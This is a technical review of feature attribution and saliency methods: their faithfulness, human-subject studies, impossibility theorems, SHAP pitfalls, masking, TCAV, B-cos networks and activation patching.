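Gradient times input was perfect in the single-marker test on the LSTM, but on BERT it put the marker first less than a third of the time. Results from one network are therefore a poor guide to another, and a developer would do well to plant a shortcut in their own model before trusting a method. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) took this approach for images and found that, on a model with a known shortcut, a smoothed and squared version of integrated gradients was more faithful than the ordinary one.

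Invented markers that always determine the label are probably easier to find than real shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues mention a real shortcut, where film review classifiers learned to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the text. They also point out that highlighting can't show how words interact, so a user who sees both markers highlighted still has to work out that their order matters.

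### Do the maps help people?

People can fail to make good use of a map even when it contains the right information. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants looked at dog photographs alongside the model's predictions and saliency maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

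With plain gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both. Most people who saw the model that relied on the background noticed that the maps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some recommended it anyway. Participants were much more decisive about the model trained on wrong labels, but they said this was because of its wrong predictions, not the maps.

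The 2022 study had 200 participants and added a group who saw only the predictions. The researchers warned half the participants about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings for the faulty model, so lower ratings are better.

| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 3 | 2 |

The concept test measures how much the model depends on a named concept, such as a tag. Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that people with SmoothGrad maps didn't reject the faulty model, even after a warning. However, the maps did make people more doubtful of that model, lowering its rating from 4 to 3, while the sound model's rating stayed at 4.

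Other studies test how well people understand a model by asking them to predict its output. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) showed 64 people with a technical background 14 photographs and asked whether a network would find a cat or a horse in each. With each question, participants saw 12 similar photographs labelled with the network's successes and errors. Half also saw LRP maps for those 12 photographs.

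People with maps were right 60.7% of the time and people without them 55.1% ($p=0.045$). The difference is about half a standard deviation, which psychologists would call a medium effect, but is less than one extra correct answer out of 14. All groups did worse than chance on the photographs that the network got wrong, because they expected it to succeed too often. When asked which features the network used, participants with maps named parts of the animal, such as legs or ears, 84% of the time, compared with 55% for the others. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that the maps draw attention away from features they can't highlight, such as contrast or lighting.

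The maps in this study came from LRP with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, a setting that Sixt and colleagues found to give nearly the same map for different classes. A better method might have helped more. However, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes an earlier study in which maps did not help people predict a system's answers to questions about pictures.

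The most encouraging results come from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), a study of 1,150 people recruited online. Participants first studied a model's predictions with maps, then predicted its output for new images without maps, so that a map couldn't give away the answer. In one task, the model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In another, it classified leaves that most people can't tell apart. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the model misclassified.

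The table shows the participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who studied without maps. The control group saw heatmaps that highlighted the eye-catching parts of a picture and did not depend on the model.

| Maps shown in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-catching areas (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
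| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM helped people predict the biased classifier's output. By the last session, they were right 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people without maps. The participants with maps had found a shortcut that nobody had told them about, which Adebayo and colleagues doubted was possible. But the shortcut was easy to find, because there were only two classes and the model relied on a large area of the picture that anyone would recognise as snow or grass.

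On ImageNet, no method helped. Colin and colleagues think that a map fails when it is hard to tell what the model used within the highlighted region. If a map highlights a dog's head and the model gets the breed wrong, the user still doesn't know whether the ears, the fur or the lighting caused the error. Each group had about 30 people, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be noise.

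Saliency maps can even hurt people's performance. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, found that the maps were no more useful to people classifying ImageNet photographs than the most similar training images were. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people who had the AI's help and its maps did worse than the AI alone.

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 such studies and found that maps sometimes improve performance but commonly have no effect or do harm. The choice of method made surprisingly little difference, and the task mattered more. When people had to understand the AI, for example by predicting its output, the maps usually helped only where the AI was wrong. When people had to classify the image with the AI's help, the maps usually helped only where the AI was right.

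The second pattern is worrying for doctors, who use a classifier to judge the image, not to study the classifier. A map that makes people more willing to agree with the AI would produce this pattern, since agreeing helps only when the AI is right. Müller cites studies in which maps led people to accept wrong predictions uncritically. Müller also notes that maps often increase people's trust in an AI without improving their performance, so asking users whether they find the maps helpful isn't a good substitute for testing the maps.

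### Comparing maps with experts' marks

In medicine, a saliency map can be checked against a radiologist's outline of the disease. But if the network relied on something outside the outline, an accurate map would have low overlap, and high overlap would be falsely reassuring.

For the network that relied on hospital tags, a faithful map of a prediction would highlight the tag and have no overlap with the bones, so it would get the worst possible score. A map that highlighted the bones would score well but hide the problem. A low overlap can therefore mean that the map is wrong, that the map is right and the network is relying on something it shouldn't, or that the network has found a real sign of the disease outside the outline.

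People make the opposite mistake when they trust a map because it highlights the object. *AttributionLab* (2023) calls this confirmation bias. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) finds the same habit in research on text. It discusses a method whose inventors recommended it because only that method marked "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative in the phrase "used to be my favorite". A person reads the phrase that way, but a classifier might well ignore "used to be".

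Sometimes we can tell that the map is at fault. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) studied brain scans in which the tumours cover only a few per cent of the image. Grad-CAM's averaging dilutes the signal from a small tumour. A tumour covering 2% of the image also takes up only about four cells of a 14-by-14 grid, so no map on that grid can show its shape.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues kept the gradients separate for each location and combined layers with finer grids. The brightest point of their map fell on the tumour 71% more often than that of HiResCAM, the best of the eight existing methods they compared. Both methods explained the same network, so many of HiResCAM's misses can't be due to the network relying on the wrong part of the image. Combining layers added 21 percentage points for the smallest objects in their experiments and only 1 point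 for the largest, as one would expect if resolution is the problem.

This doesn't prove that the new maps are more faithful. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues acknowledge cases where a map was faithful but poorly localised because the network relied on the surroundings, so they report removal and randomisation tests alongside the overlap scores.

Some recent user studies have the same weakness as the overlap scores. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), for example, 200 people looked at heatmaps of photographs containing at least two kinds of object and had to say which one the model was focusing on. The maps came from text prompts that the participants couldn't see. This is a reasonable way to test whether a map points to the object in the prompt. But if a model recognised trains by their rails, a map that wrongly highlighted the train could score higher than one that correctly highlighted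 the rails.

When a saliency map highlights a different region than a radiologist would, a more direct check is to add or remove the suspicious feature and see whether the prediction changes. In the hospital-tag study, Adebayo and colleagues used this check, not a saliency map, to establish which of their networks relied on the tag.

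## Can attributions predict how a model responds to a changed input?

People often use attributions to guess how changing an input would change a model's output. If a lender's model gives an applicant's savings a large positive attribution, the applicant may conclude that saving more would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; journal version 2024) that such guesses can be no better than tossing a coin. Their theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP.

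### Two hypotheses and one attribution

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an explanation as a hypothesis test. A user sees the attributions for one input and must choose between two hypotheses about the model, for example that raising a feature by a certain amount would raise the score, or that it would lower it. The user can use any rule to decide from the attributions. If the explanation is useful for this purpose, some rule should do better than guessing.

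The theorem applies to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. When the baseline is a collection of inputs, as it usually is for SHAP, completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the input being explained and its average score over the collection. Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' attributions.

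Suppose the lender's score depends only on savings, and the baseline is \$0, which scores 0. An applicant with \$10,000 scores 10. Completeness then forces the attribution of savings to be 10, because no other feature can take a share. But many different models fit these facts:

- Model A adds 1 point for every \$1,000.
- Model B matches A up to \$9,000, climbs to 11 at \$9,500, then loses 2 points per \$1,000.
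- Model C matches A up to \$8,000, reaches 10 at \$9,000 and stays there.
- Model D matches A up to \$10,100, then falls steadily to 8 at \$11,000.

| Model | Attribution of savings | Slope at \$10,000, per \$1,000 | Score at \$11,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| B | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 1 | 8 |

The attribution is 10 whether the score rises, falls or stays the same when the applicant saves another \$1,000. Suppose a rule predicts a rise with probability $p$ whenever the attribution is 10. It is right about model A, where the score rises, with probability $p$, and about model B, where it doesn't, with probability $1-p$. These two probabilities add up to 1 for any $p$, as they would if someone ignored the attribution and tossed a coin.

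Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this happens for any complete and linear method if the class of possible models is moderately rich. The class has to include models that can bend near the input, as B does. Neural networks easily meet this condition. If the lender used only straight-line models, an attribution of 10 would be enough to work out the slope.

### Several features

Completeness fixes only the total when a model has more than one feature, but linearity prevents the individual attributions from carrying information about how the model would respond. We can add to any model $f$ a function $g$ that depends only on savings and is zero at both \$0 and \$10,000. The difference between models B and A is such a function, and it equals −3 at \$11,000.

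Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that completeness determines every attribution for a model that depends on one feature, provided that features the model ignores get zero. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet this condition as well. The attributions for $g$ are therefore all zero, and by linearity

$$\phi(x,f+g)=\phi(x,f)+\phi(x,g)=\phi(x,f)$$

where $\phi(x,f)$ is the list of attributions for model $f$ at input $x$. The models $f$ and $f+g$ give this applicant the same score and the same attribution for every feature, but their scores differ by 3 points once the applicant has saved another \$1,000. If the baseline is a collection of inputs, $g$ must also average zero over the collection, which a second bend somewhere else can ensure.

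The one-feature example also applies to LRP when LRP conserves the score, since the only input then receives all the relevance. The general theorem doesn't automatically cover LRP, because it is about attributions that depend only on the function and the input. LRP can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

### Experiments and direct queries

Proving that an attribution method fails on some models doesn't show that it fails on trained ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. In these, common attribution methods often did little better than guessing.

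Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question concretely and then running the model on changed inputs. The lender can find out what another \$1,000 would do by running the model once more. Checking whether any raise of up to \$1,000 could lower the score takes more runs. If at least 1% of such raises lower it, the probability that a random sample of 300 raises includes none of them is at most $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%.

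These runs give a reliable answer to only one question, whereas an attribution method scores every feature at once. The user still has to decide which changed inputs to try, and for photographs that choice raises the same problems as replacing the removed pixels in a removal test.

When several features change at once, the user may also want to know how much each one contributed to the change in the score. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) divides the difference in score between an actual input and a specific alternative among the features, including the part caused by their interactions. For an applicant who plans to save more and pay off a loan, a comparison with those planned finances is more relevant than one with an applicant who has no savings. Finding the total change still requires running the model on both inputs.

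### Dividing up the score doesn't predict the response

The Berlin group developed LRP because a derivative doesn't show where a score came from. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in turn, methods that divide up the score don't reliably show how the model would respond to a changed input.

An attribution of 10 is correct for model B, because the applicant's savings account for the whole difference in output between this applicant and one with no savings. But it doesn't show that more savings would help. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain that, for a complete method, the sign of an attribution shows whether a feature contributed to an increase or a decrease between the baseline and the input. Here, that is the change from \$0 to \$10,000, while the applicant is asking about the change from \$10,000 to \$11,000.

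The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The gradient correctly distinguishes models A, B and C, whose slopes are 1, −2 and 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient succeeds when the change is small enough, and that complete and linear methods can fail even then. Simonyan and colleagues designed saliency maps to show how a model responds to such small changes.

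The gradient's advantage disappears with larger changes, and few people who look at a heatmap are asking about an imperceptible change in one pixel's brightness. Models A and D have the same slope at \$10,000, but another \$1,000 raises the score in A and lowers it in D. The gradient is right about D only for raises of up to about \$100, and it doesn't show where that limit is.

### Which models are simple enough?

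The obvious way around the theorem is to restrict the class of models. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, work out which restrictions help, in a paper they revised in November 2026. They start from a class $\mathcal F$ of models that the user considers possible. Let $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ be the models in the class that make the observed prediction, and $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ those that also have the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if

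$$\Pr_S\big(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\big)>0$$

where $S$ is a random sample of other inputs, and $|_S$ means the set of predictions that the models could make on that sample. In other words, the explanation must have some chance of ruling out predictions that the user couldn't already rule out.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
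| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even if their steepness has a limit | Functions with limits on both their steepness and how fast it changes |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees up to a fixed depth |
| A nearby input with a different label | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees up to a fixed depth |

Nearby inputs with different labels are also informative for the richer classes if the user knows that no closer one exists, but in practice search programs don't guarantee this.

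The gradient does worse here than in the work of Bilodeau and colleagues because this test uses randomly drawn inputs, which are almost never close enough to the original to ensure that the model is approximately linear between the two. Günther and colleagues show that even for linear models, adding tiny oscillations makes the gradient uninformative.

Limiting how fast the slope can change fixes this. If the slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit, a change of $\delta$ in a single feature satisfies

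$$\big|f(x+\delta)-f(x)-f'(x)\,\delta\big|\le\tfrac{1}{2}\beta\delta^2$$

Suppose the slope at \$10,000 is 1 point per \$1,000, and the slope can change by at most 0.5 for every \$1,000. Another \$1,000 would raise the score by between 0.75 and 1.25 points, and any increase of less than \$4,000 is certain to raise the score. Model D breaks this limit because its slope changes suddenly.

Ordinary ReLU networks violate it too, since their gradients can jump at the border between two linear regions. Günther and colleagues prove similar negative results for piecewise linear functions, but they also show that the gradient is informative if it is known to be stable around the input. This gives another reason to want smoother networks, although a user would need a bound on how much the network's gradient can change, not just a saliency map that looks smooth.

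In an additive model, the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, and SHAP recovers each function's contribution exactly. But SHAP is still uninformative if those functions can be decision trees of any depth. Such a function can jump anywhere, so knowing what \$10,000 in savings contributes doesn't help to predict what \$10,001 would contribute.

Günther and colleagues prove that, for these rich classes, any finite number of gradient or SHAP explanations remains uninformative, because a model can match each one by changing its behaviour in a tiny part of the input space. Their standard is strict, since an explanation is informative only if it lets a user rule something out with certainty. They leave open whether many explanations could make some models much less likely than others, which is closer to how people reason in practice.

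Restricting the models doesn't always rescue a method. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) finds that SHAP can still be misleading for models with limited steepness. Taimeskhanov and Garreau have a more encouraging result for nearly linear models. If an attribution method is complete and linear, gives zero to unused features and doesn't change abruptly when the model changes slightly, its attributions equal

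$$\nabla f(x_0)\odot(x-x')+\text{remainder}$$

Here $x'$ is the baseline, $x_0$ is any point in the input space, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The remainder is zero for a linear model, where dividing each attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the slope. The limit on the remainder grows with the model's curvature and with the number of features, so it is unlikely to be useful for a photograph with 150,000 input values. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude from their result that completeness is too restrictive, and they propose a framework that keeps linearity but drops completeness.

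### When zero means unused

People often use SHAP to find features that a model doesn't need. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that a feature's SHAP value can be zero for every input in the data even when the model depends on it. SHAP replaces features independently of one another, so it runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data, and the model's outputs on those combinations can hide the dependence.

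A feature can have a SHAP value of zero even when changing it changes the model's score. For example, two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in a dataset that contains $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ equally often. The model's scores are 0 for $(0,0)$, 1 for $(1,1)$, 2 for $(0,1)$ and 1 for $(1,0)$. At $(0,0)$, fixing $x_1$ before $x_2$ raises the average score from 0.5 to 1, and fixing it after $x_2$ lowers the average from 0.5 to 0. These effects cancel, so $x_1$ gets a SHAP value of zero, and the same happens at $(1,1)$. But changing $x_1$ from 0 to 1 at $(0,0)$ raises the score from 0 to 1.

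Bhattacharjee and colleagues also proved that a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination of the values that occur in the data if and only if the model doesn't depend on the feature for any of those combinations. Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing SHAP values. In the example, shuffling produces $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, where $x_1$ has a non-zero SHAP value. So users can answer a specific question about the model's behaviour with attributions if they compute them on the right inputs.

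### Replies and misreadings

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) dismisses the impossibility theorem as unsurprising, arguing that nobody should expect a linear summary to capture a highly non-linear model. It presents its own negative result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features together. The objection is fair mathematically, but the theorem is still a useful warning because people do treat a positive attribution as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the score.

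The theorem shows that having both completeness and linearity doesn't make an attribution a reliable guide to the model's response. Some later papers describe it incorrectly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) presents it as a proof that the two properties can't coexist, and Sarpong and Commey describe it as a conflict between reasonable requirements. Integrated gradients has both properties, so they don't conflict.

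Caraker and colleagues also proved an impossibility theorem, with a computer-checked proof, but it concerns differences between models. When features are correlated, retraining can reverse their order of importance, so no ranking without ties can both match each model and stay the same after retraining. In their example, if a credit model is retrained 20 times, income might rank as the main factor about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio the other half. The uncertainty in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem exists even for a model that is never retrained.

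A more practical reply is that imperfect methods can still be useful. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* calls the opposite view "explainability perfectionism" and treats most such criticisms as guidance for future research. Günther and colleagues agree that uninformative explanations can serve as heuristics for exploring data or debugging code. A developer who suspects a problem after seeing a map can change the input and run the model again. A loan applicant or a patient usually can't do this, and a wrong guess about what to change could harm them.

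## What can replace input gradients, and does it work better?

Some alternatives to gradient maps systematically change the input and run the model again, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Others replace pixels with concepts that people choose, build networks that are easier to explain, or change the activations inside a trained network.

### Covering parts of the image

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded how the classifier's output changed at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a picture of a car, the most active feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the label depended most on the wheel. So the parts of an image that activate a network strongly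 aren't necessarily the parts its label depends on.

Occlusion measures the effect of a real change to the input rather than an infinitesimal one, so it can find evidence that gradients miss because they are near zero. But it misses evidence that appears twice, and, like gradients, it highlighted the uninformative block in Shah and colleagues' stacked images.

Bau's *Salience Maps* (2024) lists three drawbacks of masking: the shape and filling of the mask are arbitrary, each image takes hundreds of runs, and the result applies only to that image. Removal tests also have the problem of choosing a filling.

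### Learned and random masks

*Meaningful Perturbation*, the method from *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), searches for a mask instead of sliding a square. Let $m_i$ be 0 if the mask keeps pixel $i$ and 1 if it replaces the pixel completely. As *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) describes the search, it looks for a small mask that greatly reduces the probability of the predicted class:

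$$\min_{0\le m_i\le 1}\ f_c\big(\tilde x(m)\big)+\lambda\sum_i m_i$$

Here $\tilde x(m)$ is the edited image, $f_c$ is the probability, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large mask.

The search may find an adversarial example, such as a faint, scattered mask that fools the network while leaving most of the object visible. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) notes that the mask generally needs extra constraints to prevent such artifacts, and that each explanation takes hundreds of forward and backward passes.

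To check for artifacts, the 2017 paper blurred its learned masks, turned them into simple regions with sharp edges, and used these to edit 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a constant colour, noise or blur. GoogLeNet's probability for the class fell quickly with all three. This is good evidence that the masks covered something the network needed, since a pattern tuned to one kind of edit probably wouldn't still work after these changes.

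The user still has to choose $\lambda$. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) avoids this by fixing the mask's area. For each area, it finds the smooth mask that keeps the output highest, then reports the smallest area that reaches a chosen output level. This is easier to interpret because it shows how little of the picture the network needs. But the region that is enough to preserve a label can differ from the region that must be deleted to remove it. If a photograph contains two similar dogs, one may be enough to preserve the label, while a mask that removes the label has to cover both.

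*RISE* (2018) covers an image with thousands of random masks, one at a time, and scores each pixel by the average class probability when that pixel is visible. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works on models whose weights are secret.

The same paper proposed the deletion and insertion metrics. Both metrics score masked images, which gives an advantage to methods that also work by scoring masked images. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that RISE did best on insertion while its own method did best on deletion. It suggests that spread-out maps help insertion because they restore more secondary information, while sharper maps help deletion.

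### Searching for the best removal score

Some methods published in 2026 divide a photograph into about 50 regions and search directly for an order of regions that scores well. A greedy search tries each region by itself, keeps the best one, tries adding each remaining region to it, and continues until it has ranked them all. The number of times the network must run grows with the square of the number of regions.

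*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by rechecking only the most promising regions between full scans. The table shows the paper's results for 5,000 photographs correctly classified by a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | μ-fidelity (higher is better) | Forward passes |
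|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.188 | not reported |
| Integrated gradients | 0.421 | 0.501 | 0.189 | not reported |
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.316 | 0.151 | 5,000 |
| Greedy search | 0.824 | 0.139 | 0.174 | 1,736 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 0.172 | 872 |

The searches win by a wide margin on insertion and deletion, but this is close to circular. Part of the search objective favors regions that make the class probability as high as possible, which insertion also rewards. The rest favors regions that make the probability low when they are hidden, which is what deletion measures.

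The μ-fidelity column is more informative because the searches don't optimise it. μ-fidelity measures how well the total score of a random group of pixels predicts the drop in output when those pixels are hidden. The plain gradient beats both searches in this column. On a second CLIP network, the three methods scored nearly the same, with 0.208 for the gradient, 0.210 for greedy search and 0.205 for PhaseWin. The searches' large advantage therefore doesn't carry over to μ-fidelity, although the measure may be somewhat unfair to them because they rank pixels rather than scoring each one.

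Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, see it as a strength that search optimises quantities aligned with faithfulness. Their method, TRACE, samples sets of a fixed number of regions, keeps the sets that score best, and makes their regions more likely to be sampled in the next round. Starting a greedy search from TRACE's best set raised insertion on the second CLIP network from 0.668 to 0.685 and reduced the number of forward passes from about 4,080 to 3,580. But deletion worsened from 0.046 to 0.072, because TRACE by default scores sets only with the chosen regions visible, which improved the metric it optimised and made the other worse.

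TRACE also corrected errors by models that answer questions about pictures and sometimes report objects that aren't there. Applying a single mask corrected 255 of 270 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 from LLaVA-v1.5-7B. These corrections are useful, but the search tries many masks and keeps the best one, so a corrected answer doesn't prove that the hidden regions caused the original mistake.

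Another approach is to optimise the network instead of the map. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) adds the insertion and deletion metrics to the training objective. The resulting network may be easier to explain, but its scores don't measure the quality of explanations for the network it replaced.

### Asking about concepts instead of pixels

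Even a perfect mask shows only where the evidence is, not which property of that region the network used. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), examines such properties directly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives the example of a model that rates how likely a person in a photograph is to be a doctor. A user might want to know whether the concept "woman" affected the rating.

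The user collects images that show the concept and images that don't, and records the activations they produce in one hidden layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. Its weight vector $v$, which points from the images without the concept towards those with it, is the concept activation vector. For an image with activations $h$, the sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept is

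$$S_k=\nabla_h f_k(h)\cdot v$$

*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version of the TCAV score that averages $S_k$ over all images the network assigns to the class. A statistical test then compares the result with scores for random images.

A pixel's derivative can't describe a coordinated change, such as restoring the hidden parts of the rooster. TCAV handles this objection well because a step along $v$ changes many hidden units together. The concept also doesn't have to be in the training labels, because users can define it afterwards with examples. In Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 user study, a concept test made warned participants more doubtful of the faulty model than SmoothGrad maps did.

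But $S_k$ is still a derivative, so saturation can hide a concept that matters. If every zebra photograph already has enough stripes to bring the class score to its maximum, adding more won't change the score, and TCAV will indicate that stripes don't matter.

TCAV also has the suppressor problem, because $v$ is the weight vector of a linear classifier. For example, a layer might have two units, one that responds to the concept plus some noise and one that responds only to the noise. The best classifier for the concept subtracts the second unit from the first, so $v=(1,-1)$. If the class score equals the second unit's activation, adding the concept to an image doesn't change the score, because it changes only the first unit. But the gradient is $(0,1)$, so $S_k=-1$, which wrongly implies that the concept lowers the class score.

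TCAV can also be manipulated. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* presents attacks that change TCAV's result by altering the example images that define a concept. Users can test only the concepts that someone thought of, so TCAV is better suited to confirming a suspected shortcut than to finding an unknown one.

### Models built to be explainable

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should design models that are interpretable from the start instead of explaining black boxes, because such explanations are likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated to understand or proprietary. Its example is an outside company's proprietary model, which Google used in place of the Environmental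 Protection Agency's air quality index during the 2018 California wildfires.

It also questions whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box, and argues that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable alternative. That is a good reason to try one first, but an interpretable model may not always be accurate enough, especially for photographs, where the inputs are pixels rather than meaningful quantities such as age or heart rate.

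*B-cos Networks* (2022) tries to make image classifiers explainable by changing what each unit computes. For an input $x$ and a weight vector $w$ of length 1, a B-cos unit outputs

$$|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\,w^{T}x$$

With $B=1$, the unit computes an ordinary weighted sum. With a larger $B$, it responds strongly only if the input points in nearly the same direction as its weights. For $x=(3,4)$ and $B=2$, a unit with weights $(0.6,0.8)$ outputs 5, because the directions match. A unit with weights $(1,0)$ has a weighted sum of 3, but the cosine is 0.6, so it outputs $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$. Training therefore pushes the weights to match patterns in the data.

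If we treat the cosine as a fixed multiplier for a given input, every unit is linear. The layers then combine into a single matrix $W(x)$, and the output is exactly $W(x)\,x$. The input contributions therefore add up to the class score, with no need for a baseline or a path and no lost relevance.

On CIFAR-10, a plain network with $B=2$ reached 91.5% accuracy. Versions with an extra step that picks the larger of two outputs reached 92.4% to 93.8%. Raising $B$ lowered accuracy but made the explanations better at locating objects. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) extends the approach to other common designs and confirms that weights align more closely with the input as $B$ rises. The loss in accuracy is small, but CIFAR-10 is an easy task by current standards.

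Contributions that sum exactly to the output can still be misleading. For the unit with weights $(1,0)$ and the input $(3,4)$, the contributions are $(1.8,0)$. If the second input were 0 instead of 4, the cosine would be 1 and the output would rise from 1.8 to 3. The second input therefore lowers the output, but its contribution is 0 because the explanation treats the cosine as fixed. A B-cos explanation is faithful to how the network calculated its score, but it doesn't necessarily predict what would happen if the input changed.

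People can misinterpret a model even when they can read its formula. The heartbeat classifier $x_1-x_2$ is completely transparent, but someone could still conclude from its weights that both channels carry the brain signal. Interpretable models have a major advantage over saliency maps because they remove the doubt about what the model computes, but working out why it computes that still requires data and background knowledge.

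### Activation patching

Rudin's examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. For large language models, many researchers instead try to find which internal parts cause a given behaviour. Activation patching tests this by intervening on one part at a time. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:", which a model should complete with "Spain".

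1. Run the model on this prompt and record a measure of the output, such as the log probability of "Spain".
2. Run it on a contrasting prompt with "Beijing" instead of "Barcelona", and store the activations.
3. Run the first prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored one.
4. Record how much the output changes.

If $n(x)$ is the component's activation on the first prompt and $n(x')$ is its activation on the contrasting prompt, the effect is

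$$\Delta=F\big(n(x')\big)-F\big(n(x)\big)$$

where $F$ is the output as a function of that activation, with the later layers recomputed.

This is a removal test inside the network, and it handles two old problems better than a grey square does. The comparison is explicit, since the question is why the model answers as it does for Barcelona and not for Beijing, and the replacement comes from a real run of the model. However, one activation from "Beijing" may never naturally occur with all the others from "Barcelona". Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) acknowledge in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the result also depends on the contrasting prompt and the output measure.

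Patching shows that a component affects the answer, but not what the component represents, so a plausible label such as "the part that stores capital cities" may still be wrong.

### The gradient returns

Activation patching needs one run per component. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass:

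$$\hat\Delta=\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)^{T}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n(x)}$$

This is gradient times input with the input replaced by the difference from the contrasting prompt, and it has the same weakness. For example, with the saturated function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a)$, patching $a$ from 2 to 0 changes the output by −1, but the estimated change is zero.

Kramár and colleagues found this failure in attention layers, where the softmax flattens out once nearly all the weight is on one token. If only one token's key changes, its attention weight follows an S-shaped curve. If patching moves the curve's input from 5 to −5, the weight falls by about 0.99, but extrapolating from the slope at 5 gives a fall of only 0.07. Their correction recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the later steps. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

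They also found that positive and negative effects can nearly cancel. If a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, the total effect is 1. Overestimating the reduction by 10% shrinks the estimated total to 0.1, so a small error hides an important component. To prevent this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

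The improved method, AtP\*, found the most important components more reliably in models with up to 12 billion parameters. The AtP\* paper recommends checking the top candidates with activation patching. This check exposes components that AtP\* wrongly ranks high but not the ones it misses, so the paper also estimates how large a missed effect could be by patching random groups of the remaining components.

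### How far do the corrections go?

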